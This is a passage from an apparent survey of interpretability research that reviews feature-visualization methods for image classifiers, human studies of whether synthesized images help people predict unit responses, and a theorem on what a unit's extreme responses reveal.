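Even with a good prior, one run produces one image, but a unit may respond to several kinds of picture, called facets. The clustering method from the previous section, which starts the search from blurry averages of similar photographs, also works for units in the network's inner layers. For each such unit, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most. Units in higher layers had more varied facets than those in lower layers. The researcher sets the number of clusters, so the method does not show how many facets a unit has.

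*Feature Visualization* produces varied images for a unit without using photographs. It optimizes several images together and penalizes similarity, which it measures by comparing which channels respond together in each image. In one case, a single image suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. The varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit detected fur texture instead. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. The penalty can also produce differences unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

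A third method is to use a generator and excite two class outputs at once. When Nguyen and colleagues combined "American lobster" with "candles", they got a picture of people eating a lobster from a plate. Exciting the lobster output alone might not produce this kind of image.

### VITAL: matching the responses to real photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, give up maximization. Their method looks for an image that produces the same spread of responses inside the network as real photographs do. For a class, the steps are:

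1. Choose 50 random training photographs of the class as references.
2. Run them through the network and record every channel's responses in several layers.
3. Sort each channel's responses by size, separately for each photograph, and average them rank by rank.
4. Start from a random image, run it through the network and sort its responses in the same way.
5. Compute the squared differences between the image's responses and the reference values of the same rank, and change the pixels to reduce them.
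6. Repeat from step 4, shifting the image slightly each time.

Suppose a channel has four positions and there are two references, with sorted responses (0, 0, 1, 4) and (0, 1, 1, 6). Their average is (0, 0.5, 1, 5). If the current image produces responses of 3, 0, 5 and 2 at the four positions, the targets, matched by rank, are 1, 0, 5 and 0.5. The mean squared difference is (4 + 0 + 0 + 2.25)/4, or about 1.56. The next step weakens the responses at the first and fourth positions and leaves the third unchanged. Activation maximization would have raised all four, which is how a pattern fills an image.

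Sorting discards position, so the references affect how often and how strongly a feature appears but not where it appears. Görgün and colleagues report difficulty with complex scenes such as the ambulance and the vacuum cleaner. They attribute the loss of local detail, as in an unrealistic Persian cat, to matching distributions.

For inner units, the references are the image patches that excite the unit most, and the method multiplies each response by its relevance before sorting. Relevance propagation computes these relevance values by tracing the target unit's response back to earlier layers. For example, a channel may respond strongly to the background behind an animal's ear, but that background contributes nothing to an ear-detecting unit, so its relevance is near zero and it has almost no effect on the match.

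The references also determine which facet appears. Görgün and colleagues clustered them and obtained separate pictures of a burrito and a dog's body for one ResNet-50 channel, for which MACO had produced a single mixed image.

### What the comparison measures

Görgün and colleagues tested recognizability with CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text. They checked whether CLIP matched each image to the right name among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and whether the network under study assigned the image to the intended class.

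| Images | Right class in ResNet-50 | Right name from CLIP, ResNet-50 | Right class in ViT-L-32 | Right name from CLIP, ViT-L-32 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 65.8% | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% | about 40 s |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | – | – | 1–3 min |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% | 23–28 s |
| Fourier method of 2017 | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% | – |

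ViT-L-32 is a large vision transformer. DeepInversion, an earlier method for class images, uses statistics of the network's features too, but it also maximizes the class score. VITAL's 40 seconds include processing the references. Visualizing an inner unit takes two to three minutes. VITAL also did better than MACO in a user study.

The lead over MACO is very large, but its exact size may depend on the settings. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet-50 recognized only 29.4% of the MACO images made for it. Fel and colleagues had reported that VGG16 recognized 90% of the MACO images made for a ResNetV2, even though VGG16 was not used to make them. The two teams used different ResNets, image sizes and optimizers.

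A high CLIP score also doesn't show that an image is faithful to the network. CLIP has no access to the network and only measures whether an image looks like its class. If a classifier recognized ambulances by a patch of red lettering, a faithful image might show just the lettering, and CLIP might well fail to identify it as an ambulance. On another transformer, ViT-L-16, CLIP named the class of 68.2% of VITAL's images and only 64.8% of the real photographs, so a generated image can evidently look more typical of its class than a photograph does, whatever the classifier relies on.

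The formula that VITAL minimizes for class images doesn't contain the class logit. The class affects the image only through the choice of reference photographs, and the matching uses responses from layers before the output. Swapping the output weights for "goldfish" and "carp" would therefore leave the goldfish image unchanged if the references stayed the same. The 99.9% in the table is a useful check that the images do excite the right output in the real network. However, the images can still show features that the earlier layers detect but that don't affect the output.

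Görgün and colleagues' own experiment shows how much the references contribute. They added photographs from other classes to the reference set and left ResNet-50 unchanged:

| Wrong photographs added | Right class in ResNet-50 | Right name from CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

They present this as a sign of stability, since even the worst result is far above MACO's. It also shows that recognizability can fall by 19 percentage points with no change in the network. The network's accuracy hardly changes, so checking it would not reveal that the references were contaminated.

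Görgün and colleagues reply to the general objection by distinguishing VITAL from methods that use a generator. They argue that with a generator, nobody can tell which parts of the image come from the network under study and which come from the generator. VITAL uses no second model, and its reference photographs influence the image only through the network's responses to them. The researchers also showed that the method works with photographs from outside the training set, which lowered the CLIP score only to 61.6%. This addresses the concern about a generator's biases, but the choice of reference photographs still affects the image.

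Relevance weighting partly solves that problem, but it also changes what class images show. The weighted image for "agaric", a mushroom, showed only the cap and the colour of its spore print, while the unweighted image included more of the mushroom, such as the stem. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between readability for people and faithfulness to the model's reasoning. The standard class images leave out the weighting, so the scores in the first table are for the more readable version.

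The results for inner units are better evidence of faithfulness, because they measure the unit's response. Görgün and colleagues compared synthesized images for 90 units with the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. A score above 0.5 means that the synthesized images tended to excite the unit more than the photographs did. VITAL scored 0.56. The 2017 method scored 0.31 and MACO 0.26, so the two methods that try to maximize the response tended to produce weaker responses than the best photographs did.

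### Diffusion models as priors

Diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, have replaced the 2016 generator. *DiG-IN* (2023) steered Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, toward images that excite a chosen neuron. The method shows one concept per neuron and is not meant to list every concept that excites it.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead of pixels. It fills the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the classifier's response to the image guides the next choice of words. Finding a prompt takes about ten minutes per class. An earlier method, DiffExplainer, optimized prompts that did not have to consist of real words.

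Carnemolla and colleagues compared DEXTER's prompts with bare class names, which shows how much a strong generator contributes by itself. They generated 100 images for each of 30 classes and scored how reliably the images activated the target class. For 15 classes in which the classifier relied on the object itself, DEXTER's prompts scored 87.9 and the class name alone scored 86.4, so the search added almost nothing to what Stable Diffusion draws from the name. For the other 15 classes, in which the classifier relied on incidental features such as the background, the scores were 63.0 and 43.1, so the search did find something that the name doesn't convey. The search also recovered features of the right class when it started from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the tiger class.

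Methods that use words to guide image generation are limited when no phrase describes what a unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER, one such method, on a feature from a sparse autoencoder for DINOv3, a general image model trained without class labels. DEXTER's best image produced a response of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

Their own method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model without prompts. At each step, the program estimates what the finished picture will look like, computes the gradient of the unit's response to that estimate, and nudges the picture in that direction. The aim is to draw samples from a reweighted version of the natural images:

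q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of an image under the diffusion model, s(x) is the unit's response, and β sets how strongly the response shifts the probabilities. Suppose only three images exist, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and responses of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the new probabilities are about 74%, 20% and 6%. With β = 3, they are about 13%, 27% and 60%. A higher β gives more weight to the unit's response and less to the prior.

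Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 100 features, matching them for how strongly the features responded. Four people then rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, DiffExplainer 1.95 and MACO 1.92. On an H100, a high-end graphics processor, EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image, DiffExplainer 217 and MACO 48.

Zhou and colleagues also ran two experiments on the influence of the prior. In one, they replaced the diffusion model trained on ImageNet with one trained only on 70,000 faces. The features stayed the same, but one automatic quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed. They conclude that explanations should be read relative to the chosen prior.

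In the other experiment, they added a second objective, similarity to a text prompt describing a great white shark. As they increased its weight, the pictures changed drastically, but the feature's response stayed between about 16 and 18. Very different pictures can therefore excite the same feature about equally, and a high response doesn't show that everything in a picture contributes to it. Varying the prior while holding the response steady, as Zhou and colleagues did, is a practical way to find which details are necessary to activate the unit. This works only within the range of the priors, and they caution that a prior of natural images can miss patterns that affect the model but never occur in photographs.

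## Whether people can predict a unit's response from its images

If an image explains what a unit responds to, someone who has studied it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to new photographs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, turns this idea into a measure:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

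A baseline is needed because people often guess a unit's response correctly without seeing its images. The photographs that excite a unit most are also an alternative to synthesized images. If those photographs are just as useful for prediction, there is less reason to synthesize images.

### The forced-choice test

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first experiment of this kind on units inside a network. In a typical trial, the participant sees nine reference images that strongly excite a unit and nine that excite it very little. Two new photographs, the queries, appear between them. The participant has to pick the query that excites the unit strongly, while the other excites it weakly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

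If a participant knows the answer in a fraction k of trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 82% then means they knew the answer in 64% of trials, and 92% means they knew it in 84%.

The units were channels of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. The references were either images synthesized with the method from *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthesized images and 92% with photographs. Without references they were close to chance. They answered more confidently and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthesized images. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them.

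The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, where accuracy was 72% against 91%. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't. Published synthesized images often come from hand-picked units, but in the first experiment, accuracy was only slightly higher for units chosen as easy to interpret than for random ones.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that a test should measure how a unit behaves on natural images, since that is what people mostly want to know. This seems right for a classifier that will process photographs, but it leaves open whether synthesized images are better for predicting responses to unusual inputs.

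Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later identified a more serious problem in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*: participants can find the answer by elimination. If the weakly exciting references show corn and so does one of the queries, the other query must be correct, whatever the unit responds to. To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of the unit's response range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Accuracy was still 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 participants), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

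Accuracies from this test are therefore too high, and by different amounts for different networks. But elimination probably doesn't explain why people do better with photographs than with synthesized images. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly exciting image and no weakly exciting ones, accuracy was still higher with photographs (73%) than with synthesized images (64%).

### Causes and correlations

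*Feature Visualization* gives a reason to prefer synthesized images anyway. Dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces, so photographs may not show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face. Activation maximization changes the image only in ways that raise the response, so it should produce just an eye if the unit responds only to the eye.

If people learn what causes a unit's response from such images, they should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes that response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this on GoogLeNet in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a 90-by-90-pixel square. They placed the square where it lowered the response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to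 pick the copy with the higher response.

The researchers recruited 323 people online and collected data from 50 people in each of five groups, each of which saw different references. Two of the researchers also took the test to estimate the best achievable performance.

| References | Online participants | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
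| Five photographs and four synthesized images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

By the survey's formula, synthesized images and photographs each had a utility of 7 percentage points. Even this may overstate what people learned about the units, because always choosing the copy in which the main object is easier to see gives 63% accuracy without any reference images.

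If the defence is right, synthesized images should have an advantage in this kind of test, but none appeared. The images may still isolate causes that people can't identify from them. The test was also coarse, because the square covers about 16% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph and could easily hide a dog's eye together with much of its face. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size limits the test's precision. Still, the claim that synthesized images give people causal knowledge now needs experimental support.

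In 2023, Fel and colleagues ran a similar test with MACO, their method that fixes the contrast of each wave in the image. The test had 174 participants and used class outputs from VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with MACO images as with no images, or twice as high when a mask hid the unimportant areas. Images made with the 2017 method gave no significant improvement over no images. So a better prior can make synthesized images more useful for prediction. However, none of the groups saw photographs, and the units stood for familiar classes such as broccoli and hot dogs. A participant who recognized broccoli could do well by choosing the copy in which it was still visible.

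Fel and colleagues also found that the placement of the squares strongly affects how often people answer correctly. In a pilot with 42 people, they placed the squares as in the 2021 study, and participants who saw no reference images were right 83% of the time. The harmless square often lay on the background, which made the answer obvious. For the main experiment, they moved it onto another object or another part of the same object.

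### Larger networks and harder questions

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether units are easier to understand in better networks than GoogLeNet, which is small and old. They gave the forced-choice test to more than 1,900 people, using 767 units from nine networks. The largest network had 13 times as many weights as GoogLeNet, and some had been trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

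Participants were right about 80% of the time with photographs. They did better with photographs than with synthesized images for all nine networks, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With synthesized images, participants tended to do worse on networks that classified more accurately. Synthesized images helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped far more.

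The elimination problem makes this study's comparisons between models with similar scores unreliable. Participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on a vision transformer, but subtracting the scores that Colin and colleagues measured with uninformative references reverses the order, leaving roughly 26 points for the transformer and 23 for ResNet-50. The finding that scale brings no large improvement is more reliable than the ranking.

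The study also made the questions slightly harder for two of the networks. In the standard test, the queries are the photographs that excite the unit most and least. In the first harder version, the strong query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references, and fell nearly to chance with synthesized images. This matters because most photographs that a classifier receives are not among a unit's extreme cases. The drop is mathematically unsurprising, since a function's maximum implies little about its other values.

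Colin and colleagues designed a test with no second query, so participants cannot answer by elimination. Participants study a unit and then click on the part of a new photograph where they expect it to respond. A score of 50 corresponds to the average response in the photograph, and 100 to the strongest. The units were features from sparse autoencoders for six vision transformers. The study, which also included a naming test, used data from 377 people.

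Two transformers trained on ImageNet labels scored 80 and 86. Four general-purpose models, including CLIP and DINOv3, scored between 71 and 80. A network's score was not significantly related to its accuracy on ImageNet, which fits the 2023 finding, although six networks are too few to rule out a relation. The study cannot show whether synthesized images or photographs work better, because every participant saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heat maps of where the unit responded together.

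### Replacing the participants

The 2023 study estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants' judgments with a computed measure of how similar images look. The resulting score correlates well with human results and reproduces the 2023 ranking of networks. But that ranking partly reflects how easy elimination was in each network, so matching it doesn't prove that the score measures understanding.

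*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses automated scores in place of human judgments of how clearly the images that excite a unit share a theme, and whether they contain several unrelated themes. User studies compared these scores with human perception. A clear theme should help people predict the unit's response, but the scores do not directly test whether they can.

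*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to testing whether people can predict a unit's response. Its automated procedure names the concept that a unit responds to and then predicts the unit's responses, and 21 people attempted the same two tasks. They looked at five photographs that strongly excite the unit, named the concept, and then rated the expected responses as low, medium or high. They spent an average of 25 minutes on just two units, one for bare branches and one for bodies of water, so the study is a check on the procedure and provides little evidence about units in general.

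### Naming an image and predicting a response

The best results for synthesized images come from studies that asked people something else. Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL, their method of matching a network's responses to those for real photographs, with MACO and DeepInversion in a study with 58 participants. It had three parts:

- Participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each image fitted it.
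- They saw photograph crops that strongly excite an inner unit and rated how well each synthesized image matched them. DeepInversion can't visualize inner units, so only VITAL and MACO took part.
- They described a class image in their own words, without seeing the class name. A language model then measured how close each description was to the name.

VITAL did best in all three parts. Its median score for the free descriptions was more than 0.2 above those of the other methods, and even its worst images scored around 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others. The free descriptions are the most convincing part, because in the first part the class name reveals what the image should show, as Görgün and colleagues note. The second part favours VITAL because the method builds its images for inner units from the same kind of crops.

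People may be able to name what an image shows without being able to predict a unit's response. Suppose pond plants in a photograph add 3 to a unit's response and a goldfish adds 1. A good synthesized image might show a goldfish among plants, and nearly everyone would write "goldfish". They would then expect the unit to respond more to a goldfish in a bare bowl than to a pond with plants but no fish, when the response is actually 1 to the bowl and 3 to the pond. VITAL's success at naming is therefore compatible with the poor predictions in the earlier experiments. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 people answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when judging whether features were interpretable, and these answers also don't show that people could predict responses.

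Görgün and colleagues also ran an occlusion test with 42 people. For nine inner units of ResNet-50, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. The test did not include a comparison group shown photographs or one shown no images. People reached 83% without images in Fel and colleagues' pilot, so it is hard to tell how much the synthesized images contributed. The ranking of the methods, which favours VITAL, is more informative than the percentages.

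There is some evidence that people who can name a feature can also predict its response. In the study by Colin and colleagues, networks whose features were easier for participants to locate in new photographs also got better written descriptions, with correlations above 0.8. But these correlations compare averages for six networks, so individual features could still be easy to name and hard to locate, or the reverse. People's confidence that they understand a feature is a worse guide to whether they can locate it. Participants were most confident about their descriptions for DINOv2, which had the lowest score of the six for locating features.

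## Whether a maximum describes a unit's ordinary behavior

Suppose that two units in a classifier depend on only two features of an image: a, how orange it is, and b, how fish-like its shapes are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One unit computes ab and the other computes (a + b)/2. Both reach their maximum of 1 only when a and b are both 1, so activation maximization produces an orange fish for each of them. On other images the two units behave quite differently:

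| Image | a | b | ab | (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Orange (the fruit) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grey fish | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Faded, half-hidden goldfish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The first unit responds only when both features are present, while the second adds their contributions. Synthesized images can't be used to tell the two units apart, however clear the images are, because the units differ only on inputs that don't maximally activate them.

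### How much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest images

This would matter little if units affected the network mainly on the images that excite them most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested whether they do in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They set the channels of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's accuracy and training error changed on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. For each channel, they then ranked the photographs by how strongly they excite it and added up the changes, starting with the highest-ranked photograph.

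| Photographs included, strongest first | Share of the effect, all layers | Share of the effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Each of the top 100 photographs matters about seven or eight times as much as an average one, but there are so few of them that they account for very little of the channel's total effect. A channel can also respond to a different subject at weaker levels. For example, one channel responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. A synthesized image usually produces a stronger response than even the top photographs, so it shows what the channel responds to in a range that accounts for almost none of the channel's effect.

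The image could still be a useful guide if the network processed it in the same way as a photograph, only with stronger responses.

### Comparing the responses layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argued in *Don't trust your eyes* that if a synthesized "cat" image explains how a network recognizes cats, it should excite roughly the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. They tested this on Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), using images synthesized for class outputs with the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization*. Class outputs suit the test because it is clear what they should respond to.

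The check compares two images at a time. For each layer, it ranks all the responses to each image by size and computes the correlation between the two rankings. The result is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Since only the order counts, two images would still score 1 if every response to one were double the response to the other. The unusually strong responses that synthesized images produce therefore don't lower the score by themselves.

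A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because any two images have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore scaled it between two baselines:

scaled similarity = (r_synthesized − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, r_different is the average between photographs of different classes, and r_synthesized is the average between a class's synthesized images and its photographs. If these are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22 in some layer, the scaled similarity is (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.2. A value of 1 would mean that a class's synthesized images resemble its photographs as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 would mean that they resemble its photographs no more than photographs of other classes do.

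The scaled similarity was close to 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues consider differences in the early layers acceptable, since a picture can have unnatural edges and textures and still show a cat. But the mismatch extended into the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects, and there the network should process a good picture of a cat much like a natural image of one. Some rise near the end is expected anyway, because the search increases the class output and the last layers feed directly into it.

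They conclude that these images do not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence is good but narrow. Comparing every pair of images in all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used ten random classes, ten synthesized images per class and a sample of the pairs. The scaled value is also unstable where the two baselines nearly coincide, so they left out the few layers with a gap below 0.01 and smoothed the curve through the rest. Two other similarity measures gave similar results.

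Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks process synthesized images oddly only because the images are unfamiliar. They recomputed the baselines with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which standard classifiers lose 10 to 15 points of accuracy. NINCO contains only objects outside those classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class still resembled each other far more than synthesized images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore does not fully explain the result, although synthesized images may be less familiar to the network than anything in NINCO.

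An image can be almost blank and still score highly. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white canvas and tried up to 50,000 random changes to single colour values, keeping each change that brought CLIP's encoding of the image closer to its encoding of a class name. On average they changed 0.29% of the values, or about 440 of 150,528. The resulting images look like white squares with a few coloured specks, yet their average similarity to the class name was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class.

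They then blended each speckled image into a photograph of its class in 100 steps. The similarity often dropped sharply before recovering near the photograph, which suggests that the network produces the two images' high scores in different ways. Some of the drop may occur simply because a half-and-half blend fades both the specks and the photograph. The experiment also concerns whole encodings rather than a classifier's units. But like the layer-by-layer check, it supports the suspicion that a high score doesn't show that an image has excited the network in the usual way. Bladon and Bent optimized an image for a face-selective brain region, and they similarly don't take its very high predicted response to mean that the model treats it as a face in any everyday sense.

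### Newer methods and the check

Geirhos and colleagues asked anyone who proposes a new method to run the check on it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so for a method that starts from a photograph x₀ and maximizes

h(x) − λ‖r(x) − r(x₀)‖

where h is the unit's response, r is the list of responses in a chosen early layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search exaggerates whatever excites the unit in the photograph, but pays a price if the early responses move away from their original values.

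On Inception-V1, ordinary synthesized images again did badly. The accentuated images clearly passed, correlating with photographs of their class more strongly, on average, than those photographs did with each other. But the method has two large advantages, because it starts from a photograph and uses a penalty to keep one layer's responses near those of that photograph. The penalty needs careful tuning. Without it, the images drifted toward ordinary synthesized ones, and a very strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse scores in later ones.

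An image that passes may still not explain the photograph well. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, bus-like details appeared, although the iguana had suppressed the "school bus" output. They therefore recommend adding a heat map that hides the changes in regions that didn't excite the unit.

VITAL should also do well in the layers where it matches a network's responses to those for real photographs. Görgün and colleagues evaluate it mainly by accuracy, realism and user studies, but they include a related comparison in the layer just before the output. For five dog breeds, VITAL's images were in the middle of the right cluster of photographs, while images from the 2017 method were all at a single point far from the photographs. They also used ResNet-50's late responses to compute FID distances from real images, which were 59 for VITAL, 361 for MACO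 and 422 for the 2017 method. DeepInversion had the lowest distance, 36, but CLIP could name the class of fewer than a third of its images, so an image can be close to photographs in a late layer without being recognizable.

Agreement is easier to find in late layers, where even the 2017 images came closer to photographs. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which compares synthesized tissue images with real ones in pathology, also measures agreement only there. Because of memory limits, it uses only the final features to compute the distance between a generated image and the real images of a class, so that distance would not reflect a mismatch in the middle of the network.

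Researchers have applied similar comparisons to heat maps. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) measures how much the responses in each layer of ResNet-50 change when a photograph is altered. The reasoning is that if the responses stay close to the originals in every layer, each later layer receives nearly the same input and probably continues the same computation, which cannot be inferred from an unchanged output alone.

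Even a method that passed the check in every layer could mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. Passing therefore doesn't establish that a method's images are right, although failing still counts against the method.

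### What the extremes allow anyone to predict

The check covers only particular methods, and a better method might pass it. Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem that applies even to a perfect search. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, into a response. They suppose that someone knows the unit's lowest and highest responses and an image that produces each. A real search may provide less, because it may stop short of the highest response.

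A decoder is any rule that uses those four facts to predict f(x) for every possible image x. A program or a person with years of experience could apply the rule. One simple decoder always predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. If a unit's responses range from 0 to 10, this decoder predicts 5, so its error is never more than 5. According to the theorem, no decoder can guarantee a smaller maximum error without strong knowledge about the unit.

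The proof needs only two units that share the same four facts. Take an image with a single pixel x, from 0 for black to 1 for white:

- Unit A stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 10 at x = 1.
- Unit B climbs steadily to 10 at x = 0.5 and then stays there.

Units A and B both have a response of 0 for black and 10 for white. A decoder given only these facts has to make the same prediction for both units. But at x = 0.5, A gives 0 and B gives 10, so any prediction is wrong by at least 5 for one of them. The decoder can't determine whether the response is nearer the maximum or the minimum. The flat stretches create ties for each unit's highest or lowest response, but tilting them very slightly removes the ties and still leaves an error of almost 5.

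A and B are simple functions that a network can compute with one ReLU each. The theorem shows that for every non-constant unit and every decoder, there is another unit with the same four facts on which the decoder fails this badly.

Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little:

| What the decoder knows about the unit | Can it guarantee an accurate prediction? | Can it tell whether the response is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
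|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a network with the lowest possible expected training error | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces, as with ReLU | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as pixel values rise | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
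| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex units, the proven minimum error is a quarter of the range instead of half, so it may be possible to improve on the midpoint. The slope limit matters because it restricts how suddenly a unit's response can change. If the response rises from 0 at black to 10 at white and the slope can't exceed 10, only a straight line fits. If the slope can reach 20, units A and B both fit, and the decoder again cannot tell them apart.

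When activation maximization was applied to the two-pixel unit 3x₁ + 4x₂ above, the image had a fixed norm of 1, so multiplying the best image by its response gave back the weights. If each pixel can instead take any value from 0 to 1, the maximum and minimum no longer distinguish this unit from 6x₁ + x₂. Both units peak at (1, 1) with a response of 7 and have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), but lighting only the first pixel gives 3 in the first unit and 6 in the second. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on the image could make weighted sums predictable again. A prior can thus add information about a very simple unit, but nobody has shown that it does so for the units of a deep network.

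### What a worst-case result leaves open

The theorem shows that every unit has a misleading twin, but not how often training produces one. Perhaps networks trained on photographs mostly contain units whose peaks are a good guide to the rest of their behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues leave this question open and point out that answering it would require a much better understanding of what training produces. Their examples are simple enough for a network to learn, which makes the worry reasonable, but that isn't evidence that networks do learn them.

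The theorem also measures a decoder by its largest error on any possible image, including images that no camera would ever record. A decoder might do well on nearly every photograph and still fail by this standard.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the experiments in which people predicted responses better than chance, because those participants' expectations happened to suit the units they saw. The theorem implies that the same expectations would fail on other units with the same extremes. At present, someone looking at a new unit can't know in advance whether their expectations will suit it. This seems to me the strongest objection to relying on a synthesized image alone.

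### Using the images to form hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues recommend synthesized images for exploratory use, where an image suggests what a unit might do, but advise against confirmatory use, where the image serves as proof. In the opening example, the orange fish suggests that colour and shape both matter. Testing the unit on photographs of oranges and grey fish would show whether it needs both. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthesized images mislead, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

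In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) built a model that predicts human brain activity from a classifier's responses. They then synthesized images for individual voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. The images for voxels just behind a known scene-selective region resembled upright bodies. Shinkle and Lescroart treat this result as a lead that still needs to be tested in an experiment.

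Two people in a scanner viewed images synthesized for five better-known brain regions. In four of the five regions, the images made for that region excited it more than the other images did. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one for the other. These results confirm that the images excite their targets, but provide little information about how the regions respond to everyday scenes. The evidence for that comes from a separate test, in which the model accurately predicted responses to film clips outside its training data.

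Another common reply is to show photographs next to the synthesized images. Photographs that strongly excite a unit pass the layer-by-layer check by definition, and researchers can use each kind of image to correct what they infer from the other. In *Probing the Probes*, the synthesized images for concepts such as "boat" and "horse" showed the same patterns as the most typical photographs. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which studies features inside image generators, also shows how the generated picture changes when the researcher strengthens a feature. This is more useful than another set of top images because it tests the feature's effect.

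The photographs that activate a unit most strongly also don't establish how it responds to other images. Two units can share their ten strongest photographs and differ on everything else, and Geirhos and colleagues say that their theorem extends to this case. The figures for ResNet-50 suggest that those other responses matter a great deal. A better supplement would cover the unit's whole range of responses, which can be done in several ways.

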